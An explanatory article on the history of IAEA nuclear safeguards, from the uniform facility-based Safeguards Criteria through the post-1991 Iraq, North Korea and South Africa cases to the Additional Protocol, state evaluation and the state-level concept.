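# The IAEA state-level concept and safeguards tailored by country

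## Safeguards before 1991 and the uniform inspection rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, use accounting, inspections and analysis to verify that a state's nuclear material stays in the uses its agreement allows. For decades, the type and size of a plant largely determined how often inspectors came, whichever state it was in. Since 2001 the IAEA has gradually moved to a separate inspection plan for each state, based on an idea called the state-level concept (SLC). The IAEA staff's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines the SLC as applying safeguards with regard to a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as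 a whole, within the scope of its agreement. Russia and several other states object that planning by country opens a technical inspectorate to political discrimination. The older system is the standard of comparison in that dispute.

### The treaty and the IAEA's organs

The IAEA's Statute, in force since July 1957, does not by itself give inspectors a right of entry. A state has to consent in a specific agreement, and joining the IAEA does not count as consent, according to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989). For most states, the duty to conclude such an agreement comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article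 III, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes to accept IAEA safeguards, whose only purpose is to verify that it keeps its promises under the treaty. The duty covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory or under its control, as quoted in Noah Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*. Source material is, roughly, natural or depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium.

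Three bodies run the system. The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under the Director General, carries out inspections and draws the findings. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, approves safeguards agreements and the model texts behind them. The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, passes resolutions that often ask the Director General for a report, and the 1989 Middle East study began with such a request. According to a technical booklet on the agency's methods (IAEA, 1985), the Director General informs the Board when the Secretariat suspects a breach. If the Board finds that there is a case to answer, it informs the member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly, and governments then decide on the response. The Board can do the same when the Secretariat has found nothing wrong but, for technical or other reasons, cannot verify that no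 diversion took place.

### Kinds of agreement

The safeguards agreement determines what inspectors may examine. The oldest kind, the item-specific agreement, covers only the material, equipment and plants it lists. According to Mayhew, supplier states usually required one as a condition of sale. The Board approved the first rules for these agreements in 1961, for small reactors, and by 1968 had extended them to large reactors, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Coverage can be narrow, as it was in Israel. The IAEA's 1989 study lists a 5-megawatt Israeli research reactor and some American heavy water under safeguards, and a 26-megawatt reactor at the Negev research centre to which no agreement applied.

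A comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Non-nuclear-weapon states conclude CSAs under the NPT, and the IAEA negotiates them from a model it published in 1972, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The model deliberately leaves some material outside safeguards. Safeguards begin only after mining and ore processing, and a state may withdraw material for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

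Voluntary offer agreements apply in the nuclear-weapon states, which have no duty under the NPT to accept safeguards. The state lists facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. All five nuclear-weapon states have such an agreement, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. During the 1967 treaty negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community opposed a system that bound only states without nuclear weapons. The American offer grew out of that objection, according to the introduction by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation to the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The two parties signed the agreement in 1977, and it took effect in 1980.

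Many states have little nuclear material to inspect. For them the IAEA adds a small quantities protocol to the comprehensive agreement, and most of the detailed reporting and inspection procedures do not apply until the state acquires more material. *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, by the retired IAEA official Larrimore, counts 174 states with NPT safeguards agreements, about a hundred of which started with such a protocol. The IAEA tightened the protocol's standard text in 2005, and the amended version was in force for 69 countries by September 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

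### How inspectors account for material

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 defines the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. To plan inspections, the IAEA had to set numbers for what quantity was significant, how quickly diversion should be detected and how confident inspectors should be of detecting it.

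A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for high-enriched uranium, in the figures Mayhew takes from the IAEA's glossary, and 20 tonnes for thorium. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for material lost in conversion and machining. According to the IAEA's 1985 booklet, such values cannot be deduced from physical and technical axioms alone, and the IAEA settled them by "technico-political judgement and consensus".

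The principal method is nuclear material accountancy, which relies on the conservation of matter. The IAEA marks out zones in each plant called material balance areas, chosen so that the operator can measure everything that crosses their boundaries. The operator counts and measures the stock in the area, and inspectors verify the result. The operator then keeps a book inventory, adding what arrives and subtracting what leaves. At the end of the accounting period the operator takes stock again, and inspectors verify that too. Any difference between the books and the stock is called material unaccounted for. For example, if an area starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, the books show 1,050 kg. If the second stocktaking finds 1,047 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

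How strongly those 3 kg suggest a diversion depends on the plant. The gap should be zero where the material comes in countable pieces, such as the sealed fuel assemblies of a power reactor. Where it comes as powder or solution, there is always some gap because every measurement has an error. At a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error equals 8 kg, or one significant quantity. A state could in principle hide a theft within that margin, which inspectors call diversion into material unaccounted for. The IAEA therefore sometimes accepted a detection goal of more than one significant quantity at difficult plants. It denied that this was a failure, arguing that inspectors would still have some chance, though a lower one, of catching a smaller diversion.

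Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last measurement. If the seal is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again. A camera over a storage pond records movements of fuel. These devices supplement the accounts but do not replace them. A seal may break by accident, so inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material behind it.

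INFCIRC/153 gives inspectors access through three types of inspection. Ad hoc inspections verify a state's first report on its material, later changes, and shipments across borders. In routine inspections, which make up most of the work, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material. They may go only to agreed "strategic points" in the plant and to the records. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, although they may make some routine inspections unannounced. Special inspections go beyond these limits when the IAEA finds a state's information inadequate. The extra access needs the state's agreement, and disagreements go to the Board or to arbitration. According to Mayhew, the IAEA had formally invoked special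 inspections only three times before 1992, each time at a declared location.

All this concerned material that the state had declared. Opinion later changed on whether the IAEA could go further. In its 1985 booklet, the IAEA stated that the Statute did not allow it to search for clandestine nuclear activity in member states, and that it could only check that declared plants had no undeclared flows of material to or from other places. Mayhew argues instead that the IAEA always had the authority to verify that a declaration was complete, because a comprehensive agreement covers "all" material, and that it concentrated on declared plants as a matter of practice. The text of the agreement supports him on the scope of the duty, but apart from special inspections it sets out no explicit procedure for finding what a state has left out.

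### The Safeguards Criteria

The Secretariat had worked to numerical goals since the 1970s, on the advice of a standing group of outside experts, but it had no single rulebook for all its inspectors. In 1987 Jon Jennekens took over as head of the safeguards department and, as Larrimore recalls, saw a need for more consistency between countries. He set up a project under Dimitri Perricos to write criteria for the whole department, with Larrimore as its technical secretary. After three years the project produced the Safeguards Criteria, uniform rules for how often and how closely inspectors check each type of facility. The edition for 1991 to 1995 formalised the system, and the IAEA later extended it through 1997. The rules applied under item-specific, comprehensive and voluntary offer agreements.

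In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, the safeguards specialists Valeri Bytchkov and John Carlson describe how the Secretariat worked out, for each type of facility, every plausible way an operator could remove at least one significant quantity and how the removal might be concealed, such as with false records or dummy fuel. From this it derived a list of tasks that specified which measurements to make in the field and with which instruments, how to use seals and cameras, and what to evaluate at headquarters. The goal was to detect the diversion of one significant quantity from one facility in good time. The Secretariat used the list to plan inspections and to judge afterwards whether each had met its goal.

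Timeliness had three grades, which the IAEA's 2014 document lists by type of material. Direct-use material is plutonium or high-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker can use without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor.

| Material | Example | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, unirradiated | separated plutonium, fresh high-enriched fuel | one month |
| Direct-use, irradiated | plutonium inside spent reactor fuel | three months |
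| Indirect-use | natural and low-enriched uranium | one year |

The goals correspond in order of magnitude to the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA's 1985 booklet gives this conversion time as 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and about a year for natural uranium. The goals determine how often inspectors must be able to confirm that the material is still there, which is about twelve times a year for a monthly goal and four for a three-month goal.

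The Criteria also set three levels of inspection intensity, defined by the probability of detection: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). The level depended on the material and the purpose of the visit, and was higher for direct-use material.

The Secretariat made no allowance for a state's good intentions or lack of skill. The 1985 booklet adopted the working hypothesis that a small but non-zero risk of diversion exists in all countries. It compared this with airport security, where staff treat every bag as if it might hold something forbidden without suspecting any particular passenger. The IAEA's 2014 document explains that the timeliness goals were based on the assumption that no one could rule out a state's technical capability to process diverted material into weapons-usable form. The plutonium in spent fuel, for example, is useless for a bomb until a reprocessing plant has separated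 it, and most states with reactors have no such plant. A three-month goal for spent fuel makes sense only if the state might have a hidden plant ready to run. The IAEA assumed this of every state. It hardly had a choice, because its view in 1985 was that it could not look for hidden plants, so it had no way to check whether one existed.

### A sampling example

A probability of detection turns into a number of items through a standard approximation. Suppose that a storage pond holds N spent-fuel assemblies and that the operator has replaced d of them, just enough to make up one significant quantity, with dummies. An inspector picks n assemblies at random and checks each one. The share left unchecked is 1 − n/N, so a single dummy escapes with that probability, and all d dummies escape together with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Call the accepted chance of missing the diversion β, set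 the two equal and solve for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

In a pond of 200 assemblies with about 4 kg of plutonium each, two assemblies contain one significant quantity, so N is 200, d is 2, and β^(1/d) is the square root of β.

| Probability of detection | β | Square root of β | Assemblies to check | Share of the pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.316 | about 137 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.707 | about 59 | 29% |
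| 20% | 0.80 | 0.894 | about 21 | 11% |

The approximation is good enough here. An exact count of the possible samples gives detection probabilities of 90.2%, 50.4% and 19.9% for those three sample sizes. The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognises a dummy when checking one, but whether that is true depends on the instrument.

Raising the detection probability from 50% to 90% more than doubles the work in the pond. The plutonium content of each assembly matters just as much. If each held only 1 kg, an operator would have to replace eight of them to divert a significant quantity, and an inspector who checked about 50 would have a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. For a given d, the sample grows in proportion to N, so a pond of 400 assemblies with two per significant quantity requires about 274 checks at 90%. The formula has no term for the country, so a state with ten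 such ponds would receive ten such samples, even though it could take enough plutonium for a bomb from just one.

### Ceilings, and grounds for varying effort

The Criteria worked within limits that states had negotiated two decades earlier. INFCIRC/153 sets a cap, in man-days, on the routine inspection effort a state must accept. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 of them make a man-year. The caps rise with the amount of nuclear material, measured in a unit called the effective kilogram. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of uranium at 4% counts as 1.6. A tonne of natural uranium counts as 0.1.

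Paragraph 79 allows one routine inspection a year at any site with no more than five effective kilograms. Paragraph 80 applies above that threshold. In the table, E is the site's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms.

| Site | Maximum routine inspection, man-days a year | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | 50, whatever its size |
| Plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, and at least 450 | 400 kg of plutonium: 600 |
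| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E | 500 tonnes of uranium at 4%: 420 |

The formulas allow much more inspection per kilogram of sensitive material. A plant with 10 kg of plutonium has a higher ceiling, at 450 man-days, than a factory that produces 500 tonnes of low-enriched fuel a year. The ceiling for plutonium plants stays at this 450-day minimum up to 225 kg, then rises with the square root of the stock, so four times the plutonium doubles the ceiling. This fits paragraph 6 of the same text, under which the IAEA should concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle with material from which a state could readily make weapons. The IAEA and a state may agree to change the ceilings if the Board finds the change reasonable.

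Paragraph 78 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, even when that is below the ceiling, and the IAEA negotiates the actual inspection effort for each facility. According to the IAEA's 1985 booklet, the ceilings for all activities under safeguards in 1982 totaled about 43,000 man-days, and the agreed effort was about a quarter of that, or some 11,000. The booklet describes the man-day as a loose unit, since a quick stop to change the film in a camera can count as much as eight hours of measurement.

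Paragraph 81 lists the criteria for determining the actual number, intensity, duration and timing of inspections at a facility, and several of them are features of the state. The first criterion is the form of the material, including whether it is loose or in separate items, how enriched it is, and how easily inspectors can reach it. The others are the effectiveness of the state's own accounting system, including how independent it is of the plant operators and how promptly it reports; the character of the state's nuclear fuel cycle, such as the number and types of its facilities; the degree to which its nuclear activities depend on those of other states; and technical progress in safeguards methods. The list does not mention alliances or foreign policy. It opens with the words "shall include", so it is not presented as complete. The central legal question in a later dispute was how far the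 paragraph lets the IAEA tailor safeguards to a whole state.

These grounds were in the model from 1972 on, and the IAEA used some of them. According to the 1985 booklet, the Secretariat usually considered the form of the material, the quality of the national accounting system and the features of the fuel cycle in setting the figures. In Japan and in the countries of Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation with its own inspectorate, special arrangements for cooperation could bring the agreed effort below the standard level. The rules for item-specific agreements went further in one respect, because the frequency of inspections at a reactor depended partly on whether the state had a reprocessing plant. In 1983 the Secretariat began to study a broader interpretation of the fuel-cycle ground. The booklet notes that this might lead to different inspection efforts at the same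 type of facility in different countries, which is the central idea of the state-level concept, named some twenty years later. Inspections were therefore never wholly uniform in this period. Through the Criteria, the Secretariat chose to narrow the variation that paragraph 81 allowed.

### What uniformity bought and what it cost

States under inspection benefited from equal treatment that they could check for themselves. Larrimore describes the Criteria as "comprehensive, non-discriminatory facility level safeguards". An operator who knew a plant's type and inventory could work out roughly how often inspectors would come and what they would do, and a government could compare its own burden with a neighbour's. Bytchkov and Carlson observe that the Criteria shaped the working habits of national regulators, plant operators and inspectors. Inspectors had few decisions to make about individual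 countries, which left little room for bias or accusations of it. The annual findings were similarly uniform. The first yearly report on safeguards, for 1976, concluded that none of the 40 states under inspection had diverted a significant quantity of safeguarded material, and the wording barely changed from year to year until the 1990s.

The drawback was that inspection effort depended on the size of a state's civil programme. A country with thirty power reactors had a ceiling of 1,500 man-days for the reactors alone, and the three-month goal for their spent fuel implied some 120 checks a year. A country with one small research reactor and less than five effective kilograms of material could expect a single routine inspection. Larrimore reports that NPT states with large nuclear programmes felt over-inspected and pressed for more efficiency, while the Secretariat pushed for more effectiveness.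 He gives no figures for each country's share, so the size of the imbalance is hard to judge from his account. The Euratom countries were also irritated by having two inspectorates, which had come to compete with each other.

The case for matching inspection effort to the amount of nuclear material holds only for diversion from declared plants. A large programme offers more places from which to divert, and its measurement errors can conceal more. The sampling rule also gave every would-be diverter the same odds of detection at any facility of a given type, which is a defensible idea of fairness. But a state that meant to build a weapon from undeclared material would face the same modest schedule as any other state with a small programme, and better sampling in its declared ponds would make no difference. Larrimore, who defends the Criteria against the charge of rigidity, accepts that they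 suited states that wanted to keep their obligations but were not enough for the others. In 1989 the IAEA's study of the Middle East listed Iraq's nuclear plants as two research reactors, an experimental fuel factory and a separate store, while a hidden weapons programme was under way elsewhere in the country.

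## Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol, 1991 to 1999

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted regular inspections at the plants it declared. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required the country to disclose all its nuclear material and sites and to let the IAEA remove or destroy anything usable for weapons. The resolution gave inspectors far wider powers than a safeguards agreement did, and governments supplied them with satellite pictures and other intelligence. Within months they had found a weapons programme that years of ordinary inspections had missed.

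### What inspectors found in Iraq

In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired into the air to keep inspectors away from a convoy of lorries leaving a military site near Fallujah. The lorries carried parts of electromagnetic isotope separators, which enrich uranium by bending a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than uranium-238, so the two collect in different places. The United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War because it used so much electricity, and few analysts expected to find it in use. According to Mayhew, Iraq had also tried to conceal work on gas centrifuges, laser and chemical enrichment, and laboratory-scale separation of plutonium. He reports an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by the autumn of 1993 if the work had continued undetected. The date is uncertain because Iraq was far from running its separators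 at full scale when the Gulf War began.

Inspectors had missed the programme partly because their access was limited. Iraq's declared research reactors stood at Tuwaitha, a large complex near Baghdad, and Iraq did some of its secret enrichment and plutonium work in other buildings there. Routine inspections covered only the agreed strategic points in the declared plants, so inspectors had no ordinary right to enter those buildings. The main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, which Iraq had not declared. The IAEA also had little information with which to question a declaration, and it did not systematically compare what a state reported with its imports, scientific publications or satellite pictures.

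The IAEA found for 1990 that the nuclear material under its safeguards had remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for, but this finding did not cover anything outside safeguards. In its annual report for 1991, which Mayhew quotes, the IAEA acknowledged that breaches could go undetected, particularly at undeclared plants, because of "limitations in the information available to the Agency" and in its existing practices.

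Declared material had also been at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract high-enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb. The war stopped the work before inspectors lost track of any of the uranium, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995. Checks on declared stocks therefore still mattered, since a state with a hidden workshop could turn diverted material into a weapon much faster.

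### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its first report to the IAEA, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the separation plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste, which laboratories analysed to work out when the separation had taken place.

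The dating method relies on plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the age of the separated plutonium. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

R = 2^(t/14) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two and 16% after three. If all the plutonium came from one operation, every sample should give the same date. The IAEA's samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. They showed that North Korea had reprocessed more often than it had declared, but not how much plutonium it had made, which could have been grams or several kilograms.

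Waste from the plant could have settled that question. According to Mayhew, American satellite images pointed to a store that probably held waste from the undeclared operations. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but still did not admit inspectors to the two sites.

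This was the first time the IAEA had invoked a special inspection to look for something a state had left out. Its existing authority was enough to detect the inconsistency and demand access, but a special inspection was a public accusation, and the state could refuse it. The case was a strong argument for more routine access that inspectors could request without starting a crisis.

### Checking South Africa's inventory

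South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of making highly enriched uranium in a plant outside safeguards. That September the General Conference asked the Director General to verify that its declared inventory was complete. Inspectors had to reconstruct more than a decade of production from operating records and compare the result with the uranium South Africa held.

An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called tails. If F is the weight of uranium fed in, and f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, the weight of product is

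P = F × (f − t) / (p − t)

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) into product enriched to 90%. It has made about 291 kg of product if the tails contain 0.45% uranium-235, and about 280 kg if they contain 0.46%. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the tails figure thus changes the answer by 11 kg, and over 300 tonnes of feed the difference is more than a significant quantity.

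Records and measurements alone could therefore not rule out a hidden stock of that size. South Africa did much to narrow the doubt by giving inspectors its old operating records and letting them visit places they asked to see. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them, and the IAEA extended its work to the former weapons programme. The agency found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete. This judgement about the whole state was based on records, interviews and visits, and it depended heavily on a government that wanted inspectors to succeed.

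### From correct to complete declarations

A declaration is correct if the material it lists is present in the stated amounts, and complete if it lists everything that the agreement requires. In February 1992, according to Mayhew, the Board affirmed that INFCIRC/153 covered undeclared material as well as the non-diversion of declared material. The Board also reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections and required states to supply design information earlier. States had previously sent it no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant, but the IAEA now asked for it as soon as a government decided to build one.

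In March 1995 the Board endorsed the aim of a system that verified both correctness and completeness, so that the IAEA could give credible assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Lawyers and safeguards officials still disagreed about how much this changed. Mayhew holds that the IAEA had had the authority to verify both since 1972. Valeri Bytchkov, whom he interviewed, argues that the model agreement's general provisions support verification of the whole state, but that its detailed procedures follow the older facility-based system and lead only to conclusions about facilities. Bytchkov therefore considers a new legal instrument necessary. Under either view, inspectors still lacked explicit procedures for verifying completeness.

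### Programme 93+2

In October 1993 the General Conference asked the Director General to re-examine the safeguards system. That December the Secretariat set up Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and its goal of reporting within two years, in time for the 1995 conference on extending the NPT. The staff sorted possible measures by legal authority. Part I covered measures already available under comprehensive agreements, and Part II covered those that required states to grant further rights. The Board approved Part I in June 1995.

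| | Part I: existing authority | Part II: new authority |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Details of the national accounting system and past operations; open sources | Research without nuclear material, equipment makers, mines, all buildings on nuclear sites |
| Access | Strategic points and design checks throughout a plant's life | Any place on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere |
| Environmental samples | Wherever inspectors already had access | At other locations |
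| Timing | Some unannounced routine inspections | Short notice for the new kinds of access |

Environmental sampling was the main technical innovation in Part I. Enrichment and reprocessing release tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of single particles. A particle of 60% enriched uranium in a plant declared to produce 4% fuel would need an explanation, even if the plant's nuclear material accounts balanced exactly. Particles can also arrive on second-hand equipment, so a positive result may reflect past activity elsewhere.

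States negotiated Part II in 1996 and 1997 in Committee 24, which was open to all members. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) is a history of the committee that covers the major issues underlying the protocol. States wanted inspectors to be able to find hidden work, while their industries wanted to protect commercial secrets and avoid open-ended searches. The Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the Board approved in May 1997, reflects both aims.

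### What a state must declare

An Additional Protocol (AP) supplements a state's safeguards agreement, and Article 1 gives the AP precedence where the two conflict. Article 2 lists the information a state must provide. The AP goes beyond nuclear material to the activities that surround it:

- research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, if the state funds, authorises or controls it;
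- a description of every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map;
- the scale of operations at companies that make listed items, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges;
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, with their capacity and yearly output;
- larger stocks of uranium and thorium that have not yet reached the stage at which full safeguards begin;
- exports of listed nuclear equipment, and imports if the IAEA asks;
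- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

A state must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment and reprocessing that it neither funds nor controls. This duty is weaker because a government may not know about all the research in its companies and universities.

Article 3 sets the timetable. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the AP's entry into force. The state then updates it by 15 May each year and reports exports of listed equipment every quarter. The IAEA later issued a manual on Articles 2 and 3, *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004).

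Iraq's case shows why the Additional Protocol (AP) requires states to declare some activities that involve no uranium. A centrifuge workshop may run for years without any nuclear material, and a comprehensive safeguards agreement does not require the state to report it until the state decides to build a plant for nuclear material. Under an AP, the state must declare the workshop, and failing to do so is itself a breach.

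### Where inspectors may go

Articles 4 to 6 govern visits, which the Additional Protocol calls complementary access. The IAEA must request access in writing and give its reasons. Its rights are weaker at places farther from declared nuclear material.

| Place | Ground for access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Selective checks that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
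| Mines, ore plants, declared stores of uranium or thorium outside full safeguards | The same | Look around, count items, measure and sample material, check records, take environmental samples |
| Other declared places, such as research centres and equipment makers | A question or inconsistency in the information | Look around, take environmental samples, use detectors, check production and shipping records |
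| Any other place the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples there; use other measures if the results do not settle the matter |

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of access. But if inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or design check, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The two-hour rule addresses what happened at Tuwaitha by letting inspectors ask to see a neighbouring building before anyone has much time to clear it out.

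These rights fall well short of "anytime, anywhere" inspection. Article 4 forbids the IAEA from checking the declared information "mechanistically or systematically". If a question arises, the IAEA must normally let the state explain before requesting access. For places in the last two rows of the table, a state that cannot grant access may offer another way to satisfy the IAEA, such as sampling at an adjacent location. Article 7 allows managed access, under which a state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets, safety or information useful to bomb-makers, as long as inspectors can still do their work. Article 9 allows sampling over wide areas only after the Board has approved the method.

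Inspectors use this access sparingly. In 2019 the IAEA carried out 149 complementary accesses among almost 3,000 verifications, or about one in twenty, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. Much of an AP's value therefore comes from the declarations and the chance that inspectors will ask to see any given place. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

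### State evaluation

The new information was of little use if each inspector saw only one plant's records. In the mid-1990s the Secretariat began to evaluate states as a whole. *IAEA Safeguards System*, by Bytchkov and Cooley, describes how the process works today. A state evaluation group of IAEA staff collects three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors and their instruments find, and other material such as scientific publications, trade data and information from other governments. The group checks whether the state's reports are consistent with each other and with the other information. It records anomalies and may ask for more information or another visit. It then puts its findings in a state evaluation report, which stays inside the IAEA.

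Suppose a state declares no enrichment research, but its engineers publish papers on high-speed rotors and a company there imports vacuum pumps of the sort used in centrifuge plants. Each fact has an innocent explanation. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask the state to clarify and, if the answers are inconsistent, request access to the company. The IAEA's assessment of the state now includes evidence that would never have appeared in a plant's accounts.

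State evaluation also gave IAEA staff more room for judgement. The Safeguards Criteria had made inspections largely predictable, but an evaluation depends on how a group of analysts weighs scattered evidence, some of which other governments may have supplied for their own reasons. Bytchkov and Cooley, who both worked on safeguards at the IAEA, report concerns about how thoroughly the groups review and document their work.

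### The broader conclusion

For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA normally concludes each year that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The broader conclusion is that all nuclear material in the state did so. To draw it, the IAEA needs the state to have an Additional Protocol in force as well as a comprehensive agreement, and must find no indication that declared material was diverted or that undeclared material or activities exist. The IAEA first drew this conclusion for 1999, and from then until 2003 it changed its yearly reporting from findings about facilities to findings about each state.

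The AP is a condition for finding that nothing is hidden because such a finding has little value unless the IAEA could have noticed something hidden. In a state without an AP, the IAEA can examine open sources and satellite pictures and take samples where it already has access. It has no regular right to see research that doesn't involve nuclear material, equipment makers, or the other buildings on a nuclear site, so finding no indication in those places would mostly reflect that nobody had looked.

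Even with an AP, the IAEA infers its conclusion from the lack of contrary evidence. Bytchkov and Cooley describe the standard as "sufficiently high confidence", based on all the information available, and it has no numerical threshold comparable to the detection probabilities in the Criteria. Setting one would be difficult because the probability of finding a hidden plant depends on how and where a state hides it, which the IAEA cannot know in advance.

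The IAEA draws the broader conclusion afresh each year, so a state can lose it, sometimes through no fault of its own. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, notes that the IAEA was again unable to draw it for Ukraine. The war prevented inspectors from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared, although they found no sign of proliferation. Governments have a practical reason to want the conclusion, because a state that keeps it can receive lighter inspections.

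### The figures for 2025

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and 182 of them had a comprehensive agreement in force, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's yearly Safeguards Statement. It reports that 138 of these states also had an additional protocol, and that 75 of the 138 received the broader conclusion and 63 did not. European Union delegates cited the same figures of 75 and 63 to the Board. The table compares these numbers with the IAEA's for 2024 and Bytchkov and Cooley's for the end of 2019.

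| States with a comprehensive agreement | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 175 | 182 | 182 |
| AP in force | 131 | 137 | 138 |
| AP and broader conclusion | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| AP, no broader conclusion | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| No AP | 44 | 45 | 44 |

Of the 44 states without an Additional Protocol in 2025, 32 received the narrower conclusion that their declared material remained in peaceful activities. Another 11 still had the old version of the small quantities protocol, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for such states. The IAEA reported its findings on the remaining state, Iran, separately.

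Most states that have an AP but lack the broader conclusion are not under suspicion. Of the 62 in that position in 2019, 43 had a small quantities protocol and therefore very little nuclear material. New agreements take time to evaluate, and small governments may take years to submit full declarations. Morocco first received the broader conclusion in 2024. The number of states with the conclusion did not rise in 2025, which suggests that bringing more APs into force does not quickly increase it.

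### Voluntary addition or expected standard

A state has no legal duty to conclude an AP. Resolutions of the General Conference and the final document of the 2010 NPT Review Conference call concluding one a sovereign decision, and add that an AP binds a state once it is in force. The foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* uses the word "standard" in a narrower sense than campaigners for the AP often do. The Board asked the Director General to use the model as the standard text for APs with states that have comprehensive agreements, and required those APs to contain all its measures. These states may therefore refuse an AP, but they cannot accept only some of its measures.

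The European Union calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol (AP) together the "current verification standard under the NPT", and considers APs indispensable for assurance that a state has no undeclared material. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes the pair as the "gold standard". The legal argument for this view is that a state that refuses an AP leaves the purpose of safeguards under Article III of the NPT unfulfilled, because the IAEA cannot verify the absence of hidden work without one. The argument is weak on consent, because Article III obliges a state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, and the comprehensive agreement already meets that obligation, as the Board accepted when it made the AP a separate instrument.

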